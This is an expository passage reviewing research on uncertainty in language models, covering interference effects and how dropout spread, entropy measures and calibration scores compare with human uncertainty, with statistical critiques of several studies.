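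A larger group of studies concerns proactive interference, in which older information disrupts memory for newer information. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model reads a stream of values for the same labels, each replacing the last, and must then give the latest one. This resembles a fan effect in which one label has many values but only one is still correct. Accuracy falls towards zero roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of old values, even though the right answer comes just before the question, and the models tend to give outdated values. *Unable to Forget* (2025), citing earlier research on human memory, notes that people's performance usually levels off after a certain amount of interference.

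*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found that in every one, older information disrupted newer information more than newer disrupted older. Studies of people who learn pairs of words typically find the opposite. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty that a user could see, but their token probabilities may still have been low, as they were for many of GPT-4.1's judgments of new pairs.

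### Spread in the later studies

The interquartile ranges that Cao and colleagues report are the closest thing to a measure of spread in these studies. They change with fan, widening for new pairs and narrowing for listed ones, but they describe how much the log-odds differ between pairs. Roberts and colleagues tested how much the answer to a *single* question differs between copies of a model. Scores could vary widely between pairs even if each pair's score were the same in every dropout copy.

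In the same study, Cao and colleagues show the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's accuracy across runs as error bars, but they don't test whether it grows with fan. They could have made dropout copies of Mistral and Llama 3, though not of GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not release its weights. Instead, they ran Mistral and Llama 3 once per condition, with settings that always produce the same answer.

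*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* reports that under heavy proactive interference, performance across sessions split into two groups rather than declining smoothly. A standard deviation across sessions would then be large, and it would reflect whether the model had collapsed in a given session more than how hard any one question was. Nobody appears to have repeated the original test of variance across dropout copies on Anderson's facts or on any larger fan experiment. Mistral's weights are public and Cao and colleagues have released their materials, so the test would need little computation and no new human data.

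## Why spread can miss human uncertainty

In tests from 2023, the coefficient of variation across dropout copies was higher for unusual items in masked models but lower for them in GPT-2 and related models. In 2024, the variance across copies of Mistral and SOLAR showed no significant relation to typicality. Roberts and colleagues suggested that the reversal occurred because people seldom write obvious sentences, but they did not suggest a cause for the null result.

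There are at least four possible explanations. The mean probability may distort the spread. Spread may measure a different kind of uncertainty from the one behind the fan effect. Dropout may disturb models that were not trained with it. The 2024 test may have been too weak to detect a real relation. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. The derivations are inferences from standard formulas and the published results, except where a paper is named.

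### How the mean changes the spread

Dropout changes the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For a single answer with probability $p$, the matching score is the log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose that dropout adds random noise to the log-odds, with the same standard deviation $s$ for every question. The copies are then equally unstable on all questions. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability at the rate

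$$\frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p)$$

so for a mean probability $m$, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation across copies are approximately

$$\sigma \approx s\,m(1-m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{m} \approx s(1-m)$$

With $s = 0.5$, this gives:

| Mean probability | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.49 | 0.14 bits |
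| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.47 bits |

The standard deviation ranks the item at 0.5 as the most uncertain, and the coefficient of variation ranks the item at 0.02 first, although the noise is the same for all four. (The formulas treat a curve as a straight line. The exact values differ by up to about 20%, but the rankings stay the same.)

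If the noise is the same for every item, the coefficient of variation rises whenever the probability falls and adds no information beyond it. The human-like result in masked models could therefore have arisen even if their copies were as stable on penguins as on robins. Even a small rise could produce that result, because Roberts and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on the order of the items.

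Constant noise can't explain the reversal in causal models. The probability of the category name fell for unusual items in those models too, so constant noise would have raised the coefficient of variation. Rearranging the formula gives $s \approx \frac{\sigma/m}{1-m}$. For unusual items in the GPT-2 family, $\sigma/m$ fell and $1-m$ rose, so the noise on the log-odds, $s$, must have been smaller. The mean could have produced the human-like result, but the reversal seems to be a real difference in how stable the copies were. This inference relies on overall trends, because the published correlations don't give the values for each item.

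Another way to describe the reversal is to suppose that the standard deviation grows as a power of the mean:

$$\sigma = k\,m^a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\sigma}{m} = k\,m^{a-1}$$

As the mean falls, the coefficient of variation rises if $a$ is below 1 and falls if $a$ is above 1. For example, when the mean drops from 0.20 to 0.05, the coefficient rises by 32% with $a = 0.8$ and falls by 24% with $a = 1.2$. The standard deviation grows with the mean in both cases, and Roberts and colleagues reported nothing else about it. A modest difference in $a$ between masked and causal models would be enough to reverse the sign, but this doesn't explain why the two designs would differ.

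Ecologists have had the same problem. Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, showed that six common measures of variation depend on the mean when a quantity has a lower limit or both a lower and an upper one. One of these is the coefficient of variation, which many researchers use because they think it removes this dependence. In Catalonia, the number of breeding bird species had seemed to rise and then fall as the land's elevation became more varied, and ecologists had built a theory to explain the fall. When Pellett and Valbuena measured variation in elevation in a way that does not depend on the mean, the number of species rose throughout.

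Their measure divides the variance by the mean's distance from each limit. A probability has limits of 0 and 1, so the measure becomes

$$\delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{m(1-m)}$$

$\delta$ is also the share of the total variance that lies between copies. Pellett and Valbuena proved that $\delta$ is independent of the mean for quantities that follow a beta distribution, a family of curves often used for proportions. The probabilities from dropout copies may not follow one. If the noise on the log-odds is constant, $\delta$ is approximately $s^2 m(1-m)$, which is 0.005 for the item at 0.02 and 0.063 for the item at 0.5. In that case, the standard deviation of the log-odds is the better measure, and it is 0.5 for every item.

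A medical study, *Visit‑to‑visit variability of inflammation–immunity indices and prognosis in hepatocellular carcinoma*, corrects for how the standard deviation changes with the mean. It divides each patient's standard deviation by the mean raised to a power estimated from the data. The result equals the coefficient of variation only when that power is 1. The same correction would work for a language model if its standard deviations follow a power law of the mean, but researchers would have to estimate the power separately for each model.

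The mean can also explain the null result of 2024. The variance under constant noise is $s^2 m^2(1-m)^2$, which is highest at a mean of 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides. Suppose the mean probability of "absent" is 0.4 for a typical missing bird, 0.5 for a less typical one and 0.6 for an unusual one. The probability rises steadily as typicality falls, but the variances are 0.0144, 0.0156 and 0.0144, which have no correlation with typicality. This could have happened in Mistral and SOLAR if their probabilities lay on both sides of 0.5, which the cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.20 allowed.

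### Copies that agree on being uncertain

Spread measures only doubt about what an answer's probability should be, so it is zero when every copy of the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5. The fan effect comes from competition between facts a person knows. Such competition can be equally strong in every copy, so spread can miss it.

Suppose that a lawyer appears in $f$ equally likely facts and a model has to say which one is relevant. The entropy is $\ln f$, as in the account of human memory. To calculate a variance, give each fact an indicator that is 1 if the fact is the relevant one and 0 if it isn't. The indicator has a mean of $1/f$ and a variance of

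$$\frac{1}{f}\left(1-\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

Adding this up over all $f$ facts gives $1 - 1/f$.

| Fan | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Variance for one fact | Variance summed over facts | Variance between copies that all know the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |

The variance for one fact rises as fan increases from 1 to 2, then falls, because with many alternatives any single fact is probably not the relevant one. A researcher who tracks only one fact would conclude that a fan of 10 causes less uncertainty than a fan of 2. The variance summed over all facts rises with fan, though it levels off near 1 while entropy keeps growing. Variance can therefore reflect competition if it covers all possible answers, but the variance between copies stays at zero however many facts compete.

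The same reasoning applies to the memory experiments. Anderson's subjects had learned every fact before the test, so they had all the information they needed. In the language model version, every copy had the whole list in its prompt. Researchers use dropout to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but neither experiment was designed to vary how much knowledge was missing.

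The separation is less clear in practice, because competition between answers can increase the spread indirectly by moving the mean towards 0.5. The 2024 task has only two answers, "present" and "absent", and when they are nearly tied, a little noise changes the probability a lot. If the separation fully explained the results, spread would also have no relation to human uncertainty in any model. That fits the null result for Mistral and SOLAR, but not the human-like pattern in masked models or the reversal in GPT-2.

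### Dropout in models that trained without it

Dropout was standard in training when BERT and GPT-2 appeared, but developers of more recent models have mostly stopped using it. Dropout prevents overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) explain in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that overfitting is a danger mainly when a network sees the same examples many times. Large language models typically go through their training text once.

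In experiments that trained a BERT model and two causal models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B, with different amounts of dropout, the models trained without any did best at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

| Model | Evidence about dropout |
|---|---|
| BERT | Rate of 0.1 in training |
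| GPT-2 | Rate of 0.1 in training; software defaults of 0.1 |
| Llama | None reported for the original model |
| Mistral | Software default of 0 |
| SOLAR | Its developers built it from Mistral |

The training rates for BERT and GPT-2 come from Liu, Bauer and Manning. The software defaults come from Hugging Face, whose library many researchers use to run public models. Its *GPT-2* documentation lists four dropout settings, all at 0.1, including one for the word representations and one for the attention layers. Its *Mistral* page lists only one, for attention, at 0. These defaults fit the general move away from dropout, though they don't prove how a developer trained a model.

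A network trained with dropout can learn to cope with missing units. According to *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019), earlier work had found that the best dropout rate for measuring uncertainty is the rate used in training. For a model trained without dropout, that rate would be zero, which produces no spread. The paper therefore proposes choosing a rate after training by testing which one makes the predicted distribution best fit the known answers. Roberts and colleagues instead recommended 0.1 for all models, based partly on studies of older models.

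*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) compared networks trained with dropout and networks given it only after training. The second method worked well on eight small prediction tasks, provided the researchers multiplied the variance by a constant to match the size of the network's errors. Without this correction, very low dropout rates gave far too little variance. Multiplying every variance by the same constant doesn't change a correlation, so the lack of this correction can't have caused the null result.

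A second experiment by Ledda and colleagues raises a more serious concern about the 2024 test. They added dropout to a larger network that counts people in images, and its errors grew exponentially over the range of dropout rates that had worked for the small networks. They had to use rates between 0.001 and 0.01, at most a tenth of the 0.1 recommended for language models. The network predicted quantities rather than words, so the tolerable rate may differ in a language model.

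Dropout can also make small language models much less accurate. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 models to classify answers as true or false and ran each 100 times with dropout on. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa specialised for answering questions fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. The spread across runs of such a model shows how badly dropout disrupts it, and is weak evidence of what the intact model was unsure of.

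Caiado and Hahsler also found that high dropout reduced accuracy by 27 percentage points on factual questions but by only 1 point on commonsense reasoning. They suggest that dropout disrupts the stable internal representations that memory relies on. This would matter for the fan effect, which is about memory, but the two drops are hard to compare because most of the best models were already close to chance on reasoning. Even at the lower dropout rate, four of the five most accurate models scored between 46% and 54%.

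Researchers can easily show that dropout produces some spread. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) reports a test of two causal models, the largest GPT-2 and OPT-2.7B, with dropout forced to 0.1. The dropout copies of each model disagreed to some degree on all 500 texts, and the probability of the most likely token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. But random damage to a network would also make its copies disagree. To show that the disagreement reflects uncertainty, researchers would have to find more of it where uncertainty is warranted.

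Liu, Bauer and Manning found that one method of changing stored facts worked better on models trained without dropout, although a second method showed no difference. They suspect that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, while a network trained without it stores the fact in one place. If so, a dropout mask could remove a well-known fact from Mistral by switching off the units that store it, and the spread would depend more on how the model stores the fact than on the model's uncertainty about it.

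A lack of dropout in training could explain the null result in Mistral and SOLAR, but it can't explain why the spreads of GPT-2 and BERT ran in opposite directions. Both models were trained with dropout at 0.1, and Roberts and colleagues tested them at that rate.

### How little the null result rules out

The null result may reflect a failure to detect a relation that exists. It is hard to interpret because of the filtered data, the small number of useful models, the missing coefficients, and the number of items and copies.

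Each category had about 60 items, and any one list left out about 30 of them. If a test on 30 items finds a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from −0.36 to 0.36. With all 60 items, it runs from −0.25 to 0.25. Repeating the experiment with new lists and copies produces more answers about the same 60 items, so it can't replace testing additional items.

The threshold of 0.3 also makes moderate correlations easy to miss. If the true correlation between variance and typicality were 0.2, the correlation measured on 60 items would reach 0.3 only about 21% of the time. Even if the true correlation were 0.3, the measured correlation would reach the threshold only about half the time.

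Variance is also harder to measure than probability. Suppose the copies' probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The median of 50 copies will typically be off by about 0.009, much less than the differences between items. The variance will typically be off by about 20%, because its relative error is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$ for $N$ copies. If the true variances of different items also vary by about 20%, half the variation in the measured values is error, and any correlation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. A true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28, just below the threshold.

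Averaging the variance over an item's repetitions would bring the error below 10%, but the paper doesn't state whether Roberts and colleagues did this. If they didn't, variance could fail the threshold while probability passed it, even if both followed typicality equally well.

To conclude that variance is the worse measure, researchers need to test the difference between the two correlations. With 60 items, a correlation of −0.35 between probability and typicality would be significant, while a correlation of 0.25 between variance and typicality would not. But a difference in strength that small could easily be due to chance.

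In 2023, Roberts and colleagues wrote that a test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, matters less in this kind of research because a missed effect is unlikely to do harm. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid exaggerated claims about human-like behaviour. But the doubt about variance rests partly on a failure to find an effect, and a test with low power could miss a real one. Low power cannot explain the 2023 reversal, because the researchers did detect that relation.

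### Tests that would separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations if researchers recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" from every copy and kept the data for each item.

| Test | Result that would support the explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence of the mean:** measure spread in log-odds, or compare items with equal mean probabilities | Spread now follows typicality | Spread still has no relation to typicality |
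| **Shared uncertainty:** separate the average entropy of each copy from the disagreement between copies | Average entropy follows fan and disagreement doesn't | Disagreement follows fan even among items with equal means |
| **Dropout-free training:** compare models that differ only in whether they trained with dropout | Spread follows typicality only in the models trained with dropout | Both kinds of model give the same result |
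| **Weak evidence:** use more items and copies, and report every coefficient | A clear correlation appears | A narrow confidence interval around zero |

The entropy test uses an established method. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the same separation with 100 dropout runs at a rate of 0.1. It reports that disagreement between copies grew steadily with the dropout rate. Because the researcher chooses that rate, the amount of disagreement is informative only when compared between questions.

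Liu, Bauer and Manning have released their code and pretrained models, which could be used to compare training methods. Their versions of Pythia are causal models with the same design and training text, so a difference in spread between them would probably come from dropout. The smaller versions may be too weak for the list task, but the simpler typicality test could be used on them.

Increasing statistical power mainly requires more items. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 194 items, over three times as many as one category contains. Rosch's ten categories have 565 items in total, so researchers could reach 194 by ranking the items within each category and combining the categories. Using 200 copies instead of 50 would halve the error in each variance.

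The reversal in GPT-2 needs a separate test, because none of the four explanations accounts for it. Researchers could measure the noise in the log-odds for the original nine models and for newer causal ones. If the noise is smaller for unusual items only in the GPT-2 family, the cause is probably specific to those models. If causal models generally show the same pattern, they are more stable on the items that make people hesitate, and correcting for the mean will not make their spread resemble human uncertainty.

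## Entropy and other measures tested against human disagreement

The memory experiments compared models with people who had done a related but different task. In 2025, Moore, Roberts and others in the same group gave models questions that people had already answered in opinion surveys. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of the survey answers and tested a much wider range of model measures against it. Several kinds of entropy did well, and so, apparently, did the standard deviation across dropout copies. Both results are weaker than they look, because the researchers did not score the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty about a question, and the number of answer options varied between questions.

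### Thirty-eight survey questions

Moore, Watson and colleagues took 38 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey in the United States. Pew collected between 5,079 and 30,861 answers to each question from August 2022 to August 2023. The researchers chose questions without a correct answer, so that differences between people and models could not come from one side knowing more facts. They left out questions about personal history, which a model doesn't have, and topics such as political approval, on which opinion changes quickly. Responses to the remaining questions ranged from nearly unanimous to almost completely divided.

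The study used causal language models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. Each came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The prompt labeled the answers A, B, C and so on, and asked for the letter of the answer the model most agreed with. The researchers then recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Moore, Watson and colleagues released the study in March 2025 and published it in the proceedings of FLAIRS, an AI conference, in 2026.

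### How the measures work

Most of the eight measures come from a single list of token probabilities. Suppose a question has three options and the model's whole vocabulary is six tokens. The model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "A", 0.27 to "B", 0.08 to "C", 0.12 to "The", 0.05 to "I" and 0.03 to "It".

The answer probability is the token probability $p(a)$ of an option's letter, such as 0.45 for "A". The nucleus size is the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.95, starting with the most probable:

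$$N = \min\{\,n : p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(n)} \ge 0.95\,\}$$

In the example, the nucleus size is 5. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the nucleus as a set of reasonable tokens from which to draw the next word. The 2025 papers instead define it as the most probable tokens whose total probability stays *below* the threshold. This makes every nucleus exactly one token smaller, which does not affect a correlation.

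The entropy measures differ only in which tokens they include. For a set of tokens $S$, the researcher rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and takes the entropy:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)}, \qquad H_S = -\sum_{v \in S} q(v)\log q(v)$$

| Measure | Tokens in $S$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | The whole vocabulary | 2.05 bits |
| Choice entropy | The letters of the options | 1.33 bits |
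| Top-k entropy, with k = 3 | The three most probable tokens | 1.41 bits |

The March study set k to 10. Its formulas also lack the rescaling step, which the August paper describes explicitly. Without rescaling, choice entropy depends partly on how much probability falls on tokens other than the letters. If "A" and "B" each have a probability of 0.10, the March formula gives 0.66 bits for a model evenly divided between them, whereas the rescaled version gives 1 bit.

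Self-report requires a second prompt. The March study adapted a method from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, who had found that models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always gave more than 90. They instead asked the model in $R$ follow-up questions whether its answer was correct, incorrect or uncertain, scored each reply $s_r$ as 1, 0 or 0.5, and took the average:

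$$\text{self-report} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_r$$

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so Moore, Watson and colleagues used the probabilities a model gives to "best" and "worst" as descriptions of the chosen answer. A confident model should give "best" a high probability and "worst" a low one. The researchers do not specify how they combined the two into one score.

The last two measures use a dropout population of 30 copies. One repeats the self-report in every copy. The other, the population standard deviation, is the standard deviation of each option's probability across the copies.

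### The March results

Top-10 entropy, answer probability and the population standard deviation each had a correlation with human disagreement of at least 0.3 in absolute value in most of the models. Top-10 entropy did best overall, but its correlation was weaker in larger models, while those of the other two were stronger. The paper contradicts itself by calling these three the only measures to reach that threshold in most models and then reporting that nucleus size and choice entropy did too.

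The trends with size are based on few models, and these range only from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both 7-billion-parameter models are from Mistral and the others are Llama models, so a difference between developers could look like an effect of size.

Moore, Watson and colleagues also tried to predict human disagreement with linear regression. They left out the three measures that give a separate value for each option and combined the other five: self-report, nucleus size, and total, choice and top-10 entropy. The combination's correlation with human disagreement was more than 0.6 when they fitted and tested the regression on all 38 questions. In threefold cross-validation, where they fitted it on two thirds of the questions and tested it on the rest, the correlation was about 0.5. No single measure did well on both tests.

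The cross-validated figure is the one to use, because fitting five measures to 38 questions can produce a sizeable correlation by chance. Five measures unrelated to human disagreement would on average explain 5/37 of its variance, or a correlation of about 0.37. But cross-validation left only about 13 questions in each test, and a correlation of 0.5 on 13 questions has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.82. Averaging over three tests and several models reduces the error somewhat, though all the models answered the same questions.

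### What the standard deviation was compared with

The March result for the standard deviation and a 2024 result from Roberts and colleagues concern different things, although they seem to contradict each other. Roberts and colleagues found no significant relation between typicality and the variance across dropout copies. Moore, Watson and colleagues compared the standard deviation for each option with the share of people who chose that option, whereas for the entropy measures they compared one number per question with the entropy of people's answers.

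A high correlation on that test means that the copies' probabilities vary more for popular answers than for unpopular ones, not that the copies disagree more on questions that divide people. If anything, people have little trouble choosing a popular answer.

The mean probability alone could produce this correlation, since the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean when probabilities are below one half. This would happen, for example, if dropout added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log-odds of every option.

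| Option | Share of people | Mean probability in the copies | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| B | 25% | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| C | 10% | 0.15 | 0.064 |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | 0.024 |

The standard deviation has a correlation of 0.88 with the share of people who chose each option, even though the copies of the model are equally unstable on all four options. The correlation is high only because the model gives popular answers a higher probability. This would also explain why the standard deviation and the answer probability both matched people better in larger models, since larger models in the August study generally chose the most popular answer more often.

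The paper's methods section defines the measure with probabilities, but its results section refers to the "logit output", which usually means the raw scores before softmax. This wording counts against the explanation above, because the standard deviation of raw scores has no built-in dependence on the mean probability.

Scoring by option can't show whether standard deviation rises with human disagreement. If a question has two options whose probabilities add up to one, any copy that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so both options have the same standard deviation. Across a survey of such questions, the correlation between standard deviation and popularity would be zero, even if the copies disagreed most on the questions that divide people.

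Mixing questions with different numbers of options can also produce a correlation between the model's answer probabilities and people's shares. People's shares average 50% on a two-option question and 20% on a five-option one, and so do the model's probabilities. If people split 60–40 on one question and 40–30–15–10–5 on another, a model that gives every option an equal chance has a correlation of 0.74 with people's shares, even though its probabilities depend only on the number of options. The paper groups answer probability with the measures it computes for each option, so its result probably has the same weakness.

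The March result therefore doesn't overturn the null result of 2024. A proper test would add up the variances of all the options in each question and correlate the totals with human disagreement, preferably among questions with the same number of options. The dropout runs for the March study already produced the probabilities needed for this test.

### Nearly three thousand questions

Moore, Roberts and Watson followed up in August 2025 with a much larger set of questions from the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls. They retrieved 30,571 questions from American surveys of 2017 to 2023, removed those with too few options or with percentages that did not add up, and drew a random sample. The final 2,998 questions had 3.77 options on average. They shuffled the options of each question once and gave every model the same order.

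They also removed answers such as "don't know" and "refused" and rescaled the remaining percentages to add up to 100%, because they wanted to study how models choose, not how often they decline to. But "don't know" is the most direct sign of doubt that a survey records. If half the respondents could not answer a question and the other half all agreed, the question would count as perfectly certain.

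This time they tested only measures that a program can calculate from one set of token probabilities while the model is generating text, which excluded self-report and dropout. They tested 16 measures: the probability of the most likely token, total and choice entropy, top-k entropy for five values of k from 5 to 100, and the size and entropy of the nucleus at four thresholds. They applied the measures to ten models, the base and instruct versions of three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and two releases of Mistral 7B.

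| Measure | Correlation with human disagreement on the Roper questions |
|---|---|
| Choice entropy, total entropy, all five top-k entropies | Above 0.5 in every model |
| Entropy of the nucleus, thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 | Above 0.5 in every model |
| Entropy of the nucleus, threshold of 0.75 | At least 0.3 in every model |
| Size of the nucleus | Weak, and inconsistent at some thresholds |
| Probability of the most likely token | Not consistently 0.3 |

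Nine measures passed 0.5, but not all of these results are independent. For example, top-50, top-100 and total entropy are almost equal whenever a model puts nearly all its probability on a few dozen tokens.

The March paper found that top-k entropy matched people less well in larger models, but this pattern did not appear in the later results. Moore, Roberts and Watson also reran the 38 Pew questions and found that total entropy reached 0.3 in every model, whereas the March paper had described its resemblance to people as low. They do not explain the difference.

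### Similar entropy, different answers

The models matched people's uncertainty much more closely than they matched people's opinions. They chose the most popular answer on 27% to 43% of the questions. Moore, Roberts and Watson compared this with a chance rate of 26.5%, which is one divided by the average number of options. The correct chance rate is found by dividing one by the number of options for each question and then averaging the results, and it is higher whenever the number of options varies. If half the questions had two options and half had six, the first method would give 25% and the second 33%. The smallest models may therefore have done no better than guessing.

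The researchers also compared how models and people ranked all the options, using the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs of options that the two rank in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones, and 0.5 on average for unrelated ones. The models' averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.51. Because there were so many questions, the standard error is only about 0.006, so eight of the ten models ranked the options detectably more like people than chance would, though the relation is still close to zero.

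A model's entropy can match that of human responses even when the two disagree about the answer, because entropy ignores which option has which probability. If people split 70–20–10 and the model splits 10–20–70, the two entropies are identical. The model's entropy might therefore reflect how divisive a question is even when the model gives the highest probability to an answer most people reject. But the match can also come from a property of the question unrelated to opinion, most obviously the number of options.

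### The number of options

With $n$ options, entropy can't exceed $\log n$, which is 1 bit for two options and 2.32 bits for five. If 70% of people choose the same one of five options and the rest split evenly, the entropy is 1.48 bits, more than when a two-option question divides people in half. Entropy therefore tends to be higher on questions with more options, for both people and models, and this can create a correlation between human and model entropy.

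In the following invented example, the model is most certain where people are most divided.

| Options | People's answers (%) | Model's probabilities (%) | People's entropy (bits) | Model's entropy (bits) | People's, divided by maximum | Model's, divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50 | 80, 20 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
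| 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.32 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.77 | 2.32 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Within each question type, the model is less uncertain when people are more uncertain. The raw entropies still have a correlation of 0.76 across the four questions, because both are higher when there are five options. Dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value changes the correlation to −0.99.

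The effect is also large in less contrived cases. Suppose that half the questions have two options and half have five, and that entropy averages 0.8 bits for the first type and 1.9 for the second, for both people and the model. Within each type, both vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, but without any relation to each other. The averages lie 0.55 bits either side of the overall mean, so the correlation across all the questions is

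$$r = \frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.77$$

A correlation above 0.5 could therefore appear in every model even if none of them could tell a divisive question from an uncontroversial one.

Neither 2025 paper describes a correction for this, and their entropy formulas do not divide by $\log n$. The August paper uses "normalization" to mean rescaling percentages or probabilities so that they add up to one. The correction is common elsewhere. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), for instance, divides entropy by its maximum to compare tasks with different numbers of options. Moore, Roberts and Watson have released their analysis code but not the Roper questions, which are under copyright, so anyone with access to the Roper archive could repeat the analysis with a correction.

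Dividing by the maximum would correct people's entropy and the model's choice entropy for the number of options. It would not help with total or top-k entropy, because their maximum depends on vocabulary size or on k and is the same for every question. These two measures also rise with the number of options if the model spreads its probability over the listed letters. A simpler remedy for all these measures is to calculate the correlation separately for questions with two options, three options and so on.

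The March regression has the same problem. Several of its five measures can reflect the number of answer options, so a combination of them might predict human disagreement mainly by tracking that number.

### Evidence on how much the number of options matters

Earlier work suggests that the confound is serious. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a large US Census Bureau survey and divided each entropy by its maximum. The entropy of people's answers varied greatly between questions, while that of each model's answers varied much less. The models' answers depended heavily on the letters labeling the options, especially because of a preference for "A". With each model's answers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models gave every option a nearly equal probability,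 whatever the question.

A model that behaves like this has a choice entropy of about $\log n$ on every question. Its entropy would correlate positively with human disagreement on the Roper questions if people's entropy rises with the number of options, but dividing the model's entropy by its maximum would remove the correlation. However, many census questions ask about the respondent's circumstances, such as whether they have health insurance. A model has no such circumstances, so an even split is a sensible answer. Models may respond more to the content of opinion questions. The instruct models did vary more between census questions, though in most cases this did not bring their answers closer to people's.

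The smallest model in the August study, the base version of Llama with 1 billion weights, chose the most popular answer on only 27% of questions, about what guessing would achieve, but nine of its measures still had correlations above 0.5 with human disagreement. These correlations are also suspect, because a model that barely responds to what the questions are about is more likely to reflect how many options they have than how divisive they are.

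Tests that remove the confound find weaker relations. In their larger follow-up, Moore, Roberts and colleagues did divide people's entropy by its maximum, and found a consistent but very weak match on opinion questions with varying numbers of options. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models and people on 2,000 Reddit comments, using the same 28 emotion labels for every comment. They sampled 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and correlated the entropy of the answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a version of RoBERTa trained on human labels from the same collection.

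The emotion study can't show how far the Roper correlations would fall. Only three to five people labelled each comment, so the human entropies are rough estimates, which lowers any correlation with them. Judging emotions also differs from answering opinion polls. But the emotion study tested newer models than the August study did, and none of them came near a correlation of 0.5 without training on human labels.

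### Calibration on MMLU

The August study's calibration test is free of the confound because every question has four options. Moore, Roberts and Watson used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. For each subject, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a model's uncertainty and whether its answer was right. A negative correlation means the model is right more often when it is less uncertain.

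Choice entropy did best, with mild to moderate negative correlations for nearly all models and subjects. The main exceptions were the Llama model with 1 billion weights and a few subjects on which no model showed a relation, probably because the questions were too hard. Top-k entropy also usually had negative correlations, and seemed to work best with k at 10. The researchers describe the calibration as weak but statistically significant. Their test measures only whether uncertainty ranks answers usefully, so a model that is overconfident by the same margin everywhere would still pass.

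Their second test splits the questions into those with above-average and below-average uncertainty. In each half, it counts how often each letter is correct and how often the model chose it, then measures how far apart the two sets of counts are with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when they have the same proportions. The score is the difference between the halves:

$$\text{shift} = \text{JSD}_{\text{uncertain}} - \text{JSD}_{\text{certain}}$$

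The paper labels the first half "high certainty", but it treats positive scores as good calibration, which makes sense only if that half contains the uncertain questions. The average size of the shift across models was 0.097 for choice entropy, 0.089 for top-10 entropy and 0.058 for total entropy.

This second score measures how far the model's mix of answer letters is from the correct mix, not how accurate its answers are. If the correct answers to four questions are A, B, C and D, and the model chooses B, C, D and A, the distance is zero although every answer is wrong. A positive shift means that the model's mix is further from the correct mix when the model is uncertain, as would happen if it defaulted to one letter.

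Nearly every measure correlated in the wrong direction for the instruct version of the first Mistral 7B release. The model was slightly more likely to be right when its total or top-k entropy was higher. Its choice entropy was still lower when it was right, so the problem seems to lie in the probability it gave to tokens other than the four answer letters.

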